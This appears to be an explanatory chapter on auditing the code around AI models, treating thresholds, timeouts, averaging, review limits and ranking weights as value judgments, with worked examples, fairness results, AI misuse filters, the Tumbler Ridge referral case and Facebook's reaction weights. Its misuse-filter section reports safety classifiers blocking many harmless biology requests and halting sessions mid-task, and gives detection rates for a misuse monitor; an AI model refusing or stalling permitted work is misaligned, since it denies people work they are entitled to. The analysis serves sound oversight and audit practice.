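# Auditing the Code Around AI Models: Thresholds, Weights, Stopping Rules and Retries as Value Judgments

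## What orchestration code is, and when a setting in it is a value judgment

A deployed AI system consists of one or more AI models and the ordinary program code around them, called orchestration code. A model turns an input into an output, such as a sentence, a score or a request to run a command. The orchestration code calls the models, combines their outputs and acts on the result. It contains many numbers and rules that somebody set, such as the score at which a bank's program blocks a payment, or the number of times it repeats a failed request. Many of these have little effect on anyone, but others determine who is harmed when the system gets something wrong, whether or not the person who set them thought of it that way.

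Safety reviews of AI usually focus on the model. The case for also auditing the surrounding code depends on how many consequential choices that code contains and whether a reviewer can distinguish them from the other choices.

### The parts of a harness

Engineers also call orchestration code "glue code", a "scaffold" or a "harness". In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned that a mature machine-learning system can end up as 5% machine learning and 95% glue code, and that glue code is costly in the long run.

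"Harness" is a narrower term for the orchestration code that turns a language model into an agent, a system that uses tools such as a file editor or a command line to work through a task in many steps. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) start from the formula "agent = model + harness". To find out what a harness contains, they read the source code of eleven, most of them built for programming, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They sort what they found into seven subsystems. Every harness reflects a design choice about each subsystem, even if that choice is to leave it out.

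| Subsystem | What it does | A choice someone makes there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates between calling the model and carrying out its actions | When to stop, and how to recover from a failure |
| LLM integration | Assembles the prompt and exchanges data with the model's provider | Which model gets which request |
| Tools and actions | Defines and runs what the agent can do | Which tools may run at the same time |
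| Memory and context | Rations the limited amount of text a model can take in | What to keep and what to drop |
| Safety and permissions | Controls which actions run, and which need a person's approval | Where to draw those lines |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | Whether to allow them at all |
| Extensibility | Lets users add capabilities | Which additions to trust |

Barbaste and colleagues use "orchestration" only for the coordination of several agents. Orchestration code in the wider sense covers all seven rows of the table, as well as systems without an agent, such as a program that gets a credit score from a model and then approves or declines the loan. The term "evaluation harness", which means a program that runs a finished agent through test tasks, is another source of confusion.

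The smallest of the eleven systems, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code, while Codex has about 1.1 million. Yet mini-SWE-agent's reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, are in the same range as those of far larger systems, although the figures come from different models and dates. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that most of the code in the large systems deals with safety, user experience and extensions, and has little to do with completing the task. They also compared versions three months apart and found that rules for the agent's behavior were moving out of prompts and into configuration.

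Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, covers the same material from the builder's perspective and lists 30 decisions, including how long to wait for an unresponsive provider and how many retries to allow. Joshi observes that most such decisions are "made in code and rarely written down".

### A message-screening service

A setting is a constant, rule or default in orchestration code or its configuration that someone could have chosen differently. Even a short program can contain many settings, as an invented example shows.

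A service carries 10,000 messages a day between its users and screens them for threats and scams. It uses three judge models, which are AI models that score what another model or, as here, a person has written. Each judge gives every message a risk score from 0 to 1. The program averages the three scores and flags any message with an average of 0.70 or above. It holds the flagged messages and sends the 200 with the highest scores to human reviewers, who can release them. If the program cannot read a judge's reply, it retries up to three times, and if every retry fails, it counts that judge's score as 0. In the pseudocode below, a letter marks each line that contains a setting.

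```
judges = [judge_1, judge_2, judge_3]            # A  which models, and how many
for message in todays_messages:                 # B  which messages: all of them
    for judge in judges:
        score[judge] = 0                        # C  value if no reply is readable
        repeat up to 4 times:                   # D  one call and three retries
            reply = ask(judge, message, 30 s)   # E  timeout
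            if readable(reply):                 # F  what counts as readable
                score[judge] = reply.risk
                leave the repeat loop           # G  first readable reply counts
    message.risk = mean(score)                  # H  averaging, with equal weights
    if message.risk >= 0.70:                    # I  threshold
        flag message and hold it                # J  what flagging does
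    else: deliver message
queue = flagged messages, highest risk first    # K  order of review
send first 200 in queue to reviewers            # L  review limit
keep the others on hold                         # M  what happens to the rest
```

Thirteen of the sixteen lines contain a setting. On an ordinary day the program makes 30,000 calls to the judges, and if every reply were unreadable it would make 120,000. A message with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 averages 0.73, so the program holds it. If the 0.8 were 0.6, the average would be 0.67 and the message would go through.

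The program can make two kinds of error. A false alarm means acting on a harmless case, for instance by holding back a landlord's reply about a flat, which harms the landlord and the prospective tenant. A miss means failing to act on a harmful one, so that a scam reaches its victim.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long debated this kind of choice. They call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this risk brings ethics into science itself. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, quotes Rudner's central passage before attacking it.

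Rudner's premise is that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose one factory tests a sample from a batch of roller-skate ball bearings and another tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. Both samples are clean, and the probability that the whole batch is good is the same in both cases. It can still be reasonable to ship the bearings and destroy the vaccine, because live virus in a vaccine can cripple a child, which is far worse than a bad bearing spoiling an afternoon of skating.

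Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extends the argument from the final verdict to the steps before it. Her cases come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A researcher has to choose a level of statistical significance, which is the cut-off for treating a difference between dosed and undosed animals as real. A strict cut-off misses more real effects, so regulators allow too much dioxin and public health suffers, while a lax one produces more false alarms, so industry pays for unnecessary regulation. Using more animals would reduce both errors, but a two-year study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. In practice, Douglas notes, the level usually comes from the tradition of the field or the choice of a statistics package.

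Her other case is closer to the screening program. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumors each time. The 1990 panel of seven pathologists worked at the request of the paper industry and used new classification standards meant to make things clearer. They still disagreed, so they voted, and four votes out of seven decided what a slide showed. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards. A regulator who saw only the final tumor counts could not have told how many slides had split the panel four to three.

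Jeffrey rejects Rudner's first premise. He argues that a scientist should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" does not specify what the vaccine is for. A physician may want it for a child and a veterinarian for a pet monkey, and the same probability could be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for everybody, at least one of them may get the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard does not solve this, because it is wrong for everyone with less at stake. So the scientist should give both of them the probability and let each weigh the consequences. An engineer can similarly argue that the model supplies a score and people decide what to do with it.

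Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 0.9, for example, means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that sort either, but he counted the point among the weightiest difficulties for his view and allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to it. Douglas answers that by the time a probability reaches the decision-maker, the scientist has already taken risks that nobody outside the laboratory hears about, as the pathologists did with their borderline slides. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that they have to make value judgments for pragmatic reasons, including the form in which they must communicate their results.

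Orchestration code allows a more direct answer, one that holds even if Jeffrey is right. He never denied that values enter when somebody acts, but he wanted the physician and the veterinarian to bring them in rather than the scientist. In the screening service, the judge models are in the scientist's position, and they report numbers. But the program can't wait for someone to form a view on a message that scores 0.68. Line I has to send it one way or the other, and even delivering it with a warning would be an action with drawbacks of its own. Whoever set the threshold at 0.70 therefore made the kind of value judgment that Jeffrey left to the physician.

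A company could follow Jeffrey's advice part of the way by selling only the averaged scores and letting each customer choose a threshold. A school and a forum for adults would probably choose different thresholds, much as the physician and the veterinarian would. The company would no longer decide line I, but it would still decide line C, which enters a 0 for an unreadable reply. That 0 looks like a judge's score for a certainly harmless message, although the judge gave no readable score. The customer receives an average that already includes it. Douglas's point about the slides applies here too, and it suggests that reporting scores is a weaker safeguard than it sounds unless the customer also learns how the company produced them.

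### A working test

A value judgment is a choice about which outcomes or whose interests matter more, and facts alone cannot settle it. Asking the developer whether a number involved such a choice is unlikely to help, since the developer may have copied it from elsewhere. The argument so far supports a test based on the setting itself. Under this test, a setting is a value judgment if several values for it are technically defensible and moving between them shifts burdens from some people to others.

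The first condition rules out plain mistakes. If the programmer had typed 70 where the scores run from 0 to 1, the program would never flag anything, and nobody would defend that as a policy. The second rules out choices that matter only to engineers, such as which of two equally fast methods sorts the queue.

The threshold of 0.70 meets both conditions. Suppose that on a typical day 100 messages score between 0.60 and 0.70, and that 20 of them are threats or scams. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would stop those 20 and hold up 80 harmless messages. Better measurements could make these figures more precise, but they could not establish whether sparing 20 people a threat or a scam is worth 80 delays. Choosing the threshold with the fewest total errors is also a value judgment, and a rather strange one, because it treats a late message and a successful scam as equally bad. In this example,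 that rule would keep the threshold at 0.70, with 20 errors in this band instead of 80.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, reaches a similar conclusion about training models that sort cases into two classes. Developers often tell the training procedure how much worse one kind of error is than the other. For a cancer test, they weight a miss much more heavily than a false alarm. For a bank's lending model, the ratio of the two weights depends on how the bank balances taking financial risks against financial security. The training data do not determine this ratio. Karaca calls such choices "epistemically unforced", meaning that no purely factual ground makes one option better than all the others. Karaca does agree with Jeffrey on one point, that measuring how well a finished model fits its test data is a factual matter. In Karaca's view, values come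 in again only in deciding whether that fit is good enough for the intended use. The same division applies to the screening service, where developers can measure how many scams get through at 0.70, but how many should get through is a value judgment.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) applies this division to certifying AI systems. Its proposed statistical procedure cannot start until somebody outside the development team has set the failure rate that society will accept. The paper describes value judgments of this kind as "typically absorbed silently into system design". The proposal resembles IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, under which engineers set the required level of safety before they design anything. The working test is more limited, because it can identify 0.70 as a value judgment but not who ought to make it.

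The 30-second timeout in line E is a harder case. Suppose first that the judges nearly always answer within five seconds, and that a reply that hasn't come after 20 seconds never comes. Timeouts of 20, 30 and 60 seconds would then produce the same scores and the same deliveries, so the timeout fails the test and an auditor can move on to other settings.

Now suppose the judges are slow on long messages, and on 100 messages a day one of the three judges runs past 30 seconds on all four attempts. The program enters a 0 for that judge. Even if the other two give the highest possible score, the average is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, which is below 0.70. The program cannot flag any of those 100 messages, whatever they contain. A 60-second timeout might let all three judges score most of them, but it would also raise the longest possible wait for a single judge from two minutes to four, and some of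 the people waiting would be senders of harmless messages. The choice between 30 and 60 seconds trades longer waits for senders against unflagged threats for the people who receive them, so the timeout passes the test.

So an auditor cannot tell from a setting's name, such as "threshold" or "timeout", whether it is a value judgment. A timeout's effect on people depends on the default in line C, the averaging in line H, the threshold in line I and the length of the messages. A timeout can even become a value judgment without any change to the code, for example if the provider's servers slow down.

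The test doesn't show whether anyone weighed the tradeoff behind a setting. Someone who copied 0.70 from a tutorial has weighed nothing, much like a researcher who uses their software's default significance level, but the setting burdens the same people as it would after a month of deliberation. The test also misses value judgments that trade one good against another for the same person, such as a little more privacy for a little less convenience. It is still good enough for finding settings that benefit one group by burdening another, which are the most likely to need a justification from outside the engineering team.

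### Three kinds of review

Model evaluation, system testing and code audit are three kinds of review that are easy to confuse. The gap that a single unreadable reply creates in the screening service is a good example for comparing them.

Model evaluation measures how well a model does on test data. An evaluator might give each judge a few thousand messages that people have already labeled and count the errors. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) sets out conditions under which such a score is a sound estimate of the model's average error on new cases of the same task. The test data should be independent of the model, which excludes data used to train it, and should contain enough independent samples from the same population as the new cases. But the 0, the averaging and the 0.70 are not part of any judge, so an evaluator could know the error rates of all three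 judges almost exactly and still not know that one unreadable reply guarantees delivery.

System testing runs the assembled program on chosen inputs and compares the result with what should happen. Joshi does this with scripted providers, which stand in for the real model and return prepared replies, including some that break off halfway. When Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to his own harness, 11 items held, 14 did not, and 5 were not tested. A scripted test could find the flaw in the screening service if someone thought to combine a flagrant threat with an unreadable reply. It would reveal less about the threshold. A tester would confirm that the program delivers a message at 0.68 and holds one at 0.72, but a similar test would also pass with a threshold of 0.50 or 0.90 if the specification gave that number.

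In a code audit, a reviewer reads the program and its configuration, lists the settings, and asks what else each one could have been and who would gain or lose by the change. A reviewer can find the hole by reading lines C, H and I together, without any test data. Sculley and colleagues recommended full code review for configuration in 2015, after seeing researchers and engineers treat it as an afterthought, though they were concerned with serious mistakes rather than with values. Code audits also combine well with other methods. To check how an agent's turn can end, Joshi suggests running a script over the source code to list every exit, then writing a scripted test for each one. To learn whether the screening service loses a judge on three messages a day or on 300, someone has to count the unreadable replies in the logs, because the code doesn't show how often this happens.

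## Thresholds: turning a score into an action

The screening service's threshold of 0.70 sets a tradeoff between delaying messages and delivering scams. If the score is a true probability, a short calculation shows how many delivered scams count as much as one delayed message at that threshold.

### The cost ratio behind a threshold

Suppose that a message with a score of s has probability s of being a threat or a scam. Holding it is a mistake with probability 1 − s, and delivering it is a mistake with probability s. Suppose also that correct decisions cost nothing. The program should then hold the message whenever the expected cost of holding is no greater than the expected cost of delivering:

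```
(1 − s) × C_false alarm  ≤  s × C_miss
```

Solving for s gives the threshold that keeps the expected cost lowest:

```
t = C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)
```

If a company thinks that delivering a scam is nine times as bad as delaying a harmless message, its threshold should be 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. For a message that scores 0.2, the expected harm is 0.8 if the program holds it and 1.8 if the program delivers it. So the program should hold the message, even though it is probably harmless.

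Anyone who knows the threshold t can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the cost ratio, t / (1 − t), that would make it the right threshold.

| Threshold | Implied comparison |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | A false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss |
| 0.9 | A false alarm is 9 times as bad as a miss |
| 0.7 | A false alarm is 2.3 times as bad as a miss |
| 0.5 | The two are equally bad |
| 0.1 | A miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm |

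Small changes to a threshold matter most near the ends of the scale. Raising one from 0.50 to 0.59 changes the implied ratio from 1 to about 1.4, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 changes the ratio from 9 to 99.

Taken at face value, the screening service's 0.70 threshold implies that a landlord's late reply is more than twice as bad as a successful scam. Perhaps nobody at the company believes that. But the comparison gives an auditor a better question than "why 0.70?", because a manager with no view on the number may well have one on whether a delay is worse than a fraud.

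The assumption that correct decisions have no downside is often false. Suppose a person has to check every message the program holds, and each check is as bad as one false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold rises from 0.1 to (1 + 1) / (1 + 9) = 0.2. An auditor who didn't know about the checks would work backwards from 0.2 and conclude that the company considers a miss only four times as bad as a false alarm. The formula also treats all false alarms as equally bad, although a delayed birthday greeting matters less than a delayed reply about a flat.

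### When the score is not a probability

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcome occurs, so that 70% of messages with a score of 0.7 are harmful. The screening service's scores are not calibrated. Of the 100 messages a day that score between 0.60 and 0.70, only 20 are threats or scams. If the scores were calibrated, about 65 would be.

Suppose the judges also exaggerate slightly higher up the scale, and a quarter of the messages scoring about 0.70 are harmful. The program then starts holding messages at a real probability of 0.25, and the implied ratio is 0.25 / 0.75, or one to three. A miss counts as three times as bad as a false alarm, although the number in the code, read as a probability, implies that false alarms are worse. An auditor who read only the code would get the company's priorities the wrong way round. To get them right, the auditor needs a sample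 of messages scoring near the threshold, labeled by people as harmful or harmless.

The ratio can also change while the threshold stays the same. If the provider of a judge model releases a new version that gives lower scores, half of the messages at 0.70 might be harmful instead of a quarter. The service would then treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. This change would not appear in the code's history, because nobody would have edited line I.

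### Thresholds set by capacity

When the program flags more than 200 messages in a day, the limit of 200 reviews in line L matters more than the threshold. Suppose 4% of messages score 0.70 or above. On a day with 5,000 messages, the program flags 200, and reviewers see them all. On an ordinary day with 10,000 messages, it flags 400, so 200 stay on hold with nobody to release them. The queue puts the highest scores first, so the unreviewed messages are the flagged ones most likely to be harmless.

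The company might decide this is unfair to senders and change line M so that the program delivers any flagged message reviewers have no time for. The real threshold then becomes the score of the 200th message in the queue, which depends on how many messages arrive. In the table below, 4% of messages have at least a 0.25 probability of being harmful, 2% have at least 0.50, and 1% have at least 0.75.

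| Messages that day | Share that 200 reviews cover | Probability of harm at the cut-off | Implied comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.25 | A miss is 3 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.50 | The two are equally bad |
| 20,000 | 1% | 0.75 | A false alarm is 3 times as bad as a miss |

From the quiet day to the busy one, the weight on a miss relative to a false alarm falls to a ninth of its earlier value, though nobody at the company decided that it should. On the two busier days, lowering the threshold in line I from 0.70 to 0.65 would make no difference, because the extra messages would go to the end of a queue that is already too long. A wave of scams makes the problem worse because it fills the queue with high-scoring messages, which raises the cut-off just when more people are trying to defraud users.

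A fixed number of reviewers can still be reasonable, because staff cost money. But keeping the same cost ratio on the busy day as on the quiet one would take 800 reviews instead of 200. The company therefore makes part of the value judgment when it sets the staffing budget, which a code audit would not normally cover.

### One threshold, two groups

Even a calibrated score and a fixed threshold can burden two groups very differently. Suppose the service carries messages in two languages, X and Y, and a gang of fraudsters writes mostly in X. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every message scores either 0.60 or 0.05, the scores are calibrated in both languages, and the threshold is 0.50.

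| | Language X | Language Y |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages | 160 (16%) | 72 (7.2%) |
| Messages scoring 0.60, which the program holds | 200, of which 120 are harmful | 40, of which 24 are harmful |
| Messages scoring 0.05, which it delivers | 800, of which 40 are harmful | 960, of which 48 are harmful |
| Harmless messages on hold | 80 of 840 (9.5%) | 16 of 928 (1.7%) |
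| Harmful messages delivered | 40 of 160 (25%) | 48 of 72 (67%) |

A score of 0.60 means the same in both languages, and the program applies the same rule to everyone. Yet an honest person who writes in X is more than five times as likely to have a message held as an honest person who writes in Y. Two thirds of the harmful messages in Y get through, compared with a quarter of those in X. These differences come from the base rate, the share of messages in each language that are harmful.

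Better engineering cannot remove the conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect. Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), derived an equation that connects the quantities in the table. Here p is the base rate and v is the share of held messages that are harmful, which is 60% in both languages:

```
false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − miss rate)
```

If v is the same for two groups but p differs, the groups cannot have both the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate unless the program makes no false alarms. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, harmful cases have the same average score in both groups,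 and harmless cases do too. Scores can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high-risk much more often than white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind the score replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Both findings can be true, for the same reason as in the table.

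The screening company could try to equalize the false-alarm rates by giving each language its own threshold. It would then hold a message in Y at a lower probability of harm than a message in X, which under the cost formula means treating a missed scam as worse when the victim reads Y. With a single threshold, honest writers of X have their messages held more often because more scams are written in X. Neither choice is neutral, and the base rates may be unreliable, for example if the company found more scams in X because it looked harder there.

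### Misuse filters and their false alarms

AI companies use similar filters to stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort requests into categories. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

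The formula shows why a fallback makes a strict filter easier to defend. Suppose that helping one attacker is 1,000 times as bad as refusing one harmless user. The best threshold is then about 0.1%, so the filter should stop a request even if it has only a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous. If the filter falls back to a weaker answer instead of refusing, and that is only a tenth as bad for the user, the best threshold drops to about 0.01%. Almost everyone the filter stops at such low thresholds is harmless, but stopping them is still justified if helping an attacker is that much worse.

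*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should catch, retrained it, and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about lab results or symptoms now get through far more often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so much of the burden still falls on professional researchers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer interventions in cybersecurity.

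A cut of 85% could come from a higher threshold, which usually lets more dangerous requests through, or from a better classifier, which can reduce false alarms without doing so. Anthropic's explanation has elements of both. It describes a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones (those that could serve good or bad ends), but its diagram also shows the boundary moving toward the dangerous side, through a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't work out the relative weight the filter implies for misses and false alarms, before or after the change.

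Commercial pressure mostly favors fewer false alarms. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. People who might die in an attack that a filter failed to prevent don't send the company complaints, and usually nobody knows who they are. A company that adjusts its filters according to user feedback will therefore hear much more about false alarms than about dangerous requests that the filters missed.

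Anthropic has published more complete figures for a different check, in which the model assesses each conversation after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this check on Fable 5. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages don't account for harmful conversations that both the check and the classifier miss.

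Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most of the check's flags can be false alarms if the base rate is low. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag one conversation in 1,000. Out of a million conversations, the check would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag about 9,990, so around 93% of its flags would be false alarms. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer look, but it would be hard to accept if each flag led to a ban or a call to the police.

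### The two thresholds in the Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

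OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the earlier decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. OpenAI shut the account down for breaking the rules, but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a police referral.

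According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and management decided against it. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, another summary of the Journal's reporting, reports that OpenAI usually made 15 to 30 referrals a year. Some staff wanted more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

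So the account crossed the threshold in the code but not the one that people applied. A more sensitive detector would not have changed the decision in June 2025, because the existing one had already flagged the account. A model evaluation or an audit limited to the code would also have missed the problem. The reviewers' criterion is written in words, but it is still a threshold because the action taken depends on whether a case meets it. Several versions of that criterion are defensible.

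OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) shows how the stages fit together. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag possible problems. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

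False alarms do more harm at each successive stage. At the first, a stranger reads a private conversation. After that, a harmless user may lose an account, and at the last stage police may arrive at someone's home. If a miss does about the same harm at every stage, the formula implies a higher threshold at each one. This is a good reason to require more evidence for a referral than for a flag, although it doesn't establish how much more.

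#### The revised criteria

O'Leary's letter announced a lower threshold for police referrals. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

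OpenAI had consulted experts on these criteria "several months" before the letter, so at least part of the revision began before the attack. The letter doesn't mention reviewing accounts that the company had banned under the old criteria. Lowering a threshold automatically affects only new cases, so someone has to decide to reopen old ones.

O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically assess the thresholds in its automated systems for detecting possible violence. This would not have helped with the first account, but the letter also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognizing returning banned users did not catch. The company found that account only after her name became public. This failure was in the automated system, though O'Leary did not explain whether a threshold or something else caused it.

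#### The case for a high threshold

Reviewers see many conversations about violence, and almost none of them precede an attack. People write crime fiction, ask about the news, or describe frightening thoughts that they would never act on. One conversation that preceded a massacre therefore does not by itself show that the threshold was too high.

Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. A looser criterion identifies four of the five, and also 5% of everyone else. The company then reports about 500 harmless people to the police along with the four dangerous ones. This is worthwhile if failing to prevent an attack is more than 125 times as bad as a mistaken report. Many people would accept that ratio for a mass shooting. But if the police can stop only one in four of the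 attackers reported to them, the ratio has to be more than 500.

The harm of a mistaken report is also hard to quantify. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Users who know a company may report them might stop talking about violent thoughts, including people a chatbot could have directed to help. And a company that reads conversations to find future criminals is doing a form of surveillance, even if its intentions are good. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that experts urged caution when the Canadian government threatened a new law.

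These arguments support a high threshold, but not necessarily the one OpenAI had. The company has since moved to more flexible criteria, which may catch more attackers but may also lead it to report more harmless people. To judge the new criteria, outsiders would need to know not only that they catch one known attacker, but also how many other accounts OpenAI would report under them. OpenAI could estimate that number by applying the old and new criteria to past cases.

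The right threshold also depends on the kind of harm, and the law already sets one for some kinds. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, while the Journal's account gives 15 to 30 police referrals a year. The two figures cover very different material, since an illegal image is an offense in itself and a violent story usually isn't, but they show how far apart two reporting thresholds at the same company can be.

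#### Lawsuits and inquiries

Several courts and public bodies are now examining the decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported that teachers, students and a principal sued OpenAI in a federal court in California on September 2. They allege that the company knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone. British Columbia sued later that month, claiming that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If that is true, the reviewers and the leaders applied different thresholds to the same evidence.

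British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had asked a court to review the commissioner's order to produce documents. In California, a judge ruled on December 3 that most of the shooter's ChatGPT logs should become public, with exceptions that include conversations with tactical advice about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

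OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, sets out the company's argument that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. In defense of the model, OpenAI also pointed out that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. An auditor would also want to know whether the surrounding code added up such refusals over time or treated each one separately.

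If the court agrees with OpenAI about the duty to warn, the company will remain largely free to choose its own threshold for telling the police about a violent user. Within weeks of the attack, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold for AI companies instead (Fortune, 2026).

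## Weights and aggregation: combining several scores into one

A threshold applies to a single number, but many systems start with several. The screening service has three scores for every message, and line H takes their mean. With the same scores and the same threshold of 0.70, a different rule for combining them can hold a message that the mean lets through.

### Weights as exchange rates

A common way to combine different measurements is a weighted sum. The program multiplies each measurement by a score weight, which fixes how much it counts against the others, and adds the results:

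```
total = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂
```

If x₁ rises by one unit, the total rises by w₁. x₂ must then fall by w₁ / w₂ units to keep the total the same. The ratio of the weights is therefore an exchange rate between the two things the program measures.

Suppose a hospital's program ranks patients waiting for a scan by adding 2 × pain (on a scale from 0 to 10) to the number of weeks they have waited. One point of pain then counts as much as two weeks of waiting. Many doctors would have a view on whether a patient in slightly more pain should go ahead of someone who has waited two weeks longer, but few would have one on whether the 2 should be a 3.

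Doubling both weights would leave the order of patients unchanged, so an auditor should look at the ratio between them. The effect of that ratio depends on the units. If a programmer started recording the wait in days instead of weeks and left the weights alone, a point of pain would be worth two days of waiting instead of two weeks, and the patients who had waited longest would move up the list. Nobody could spot this mistake from the weights alone.

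### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook's ranking formula determines which posts appear near the top of a user's feed. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported from internal documents that, starting in 2017, the formula gave an emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) five times the weight of a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that picking an emoji takes an extra step, so the post had probably made a stronger impression. That may well be true, but a stronger impression isn't necessarily better for the user, let alone five times better.

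The Post's headline led many people to believe that Facebook had singled out anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* corrected this by explaining that all five reactions had the same weight, so a "love" also counted as five likes. The Post's article mentioned this too, but Techdirt's writer missed it on a first reading.

Equal weights here let a post climb the feed as easily by upsetting people as by delighting them, even though equal weights can look like the neutral choice. Facebook later changed the weights, and the last two rows of the table apply the figures Techdirt reports to a pair of invented posts.

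| | 2017 | 2018 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Love, sad | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Haha, wow | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Angry | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| News of a baby: 200 likes, 10 "love" | 250 | 250 | 220 |
| A political rumor: 40 likes, 50 "angry" | 290 | 240 | 40 |

With the 2017 weights, the rumor post ranks above the baby post, although more than twice as many people reacted to the baby post. The small cut in 2018 reverses the order. But the real formula included other factors, and a reply to a post could count for as much as 30 likes. One such reply to the rumor post would have returned it to first place in 2018. Techdirt suggests that these larger weights are part of the reason Facebook did little about the emoji at first.

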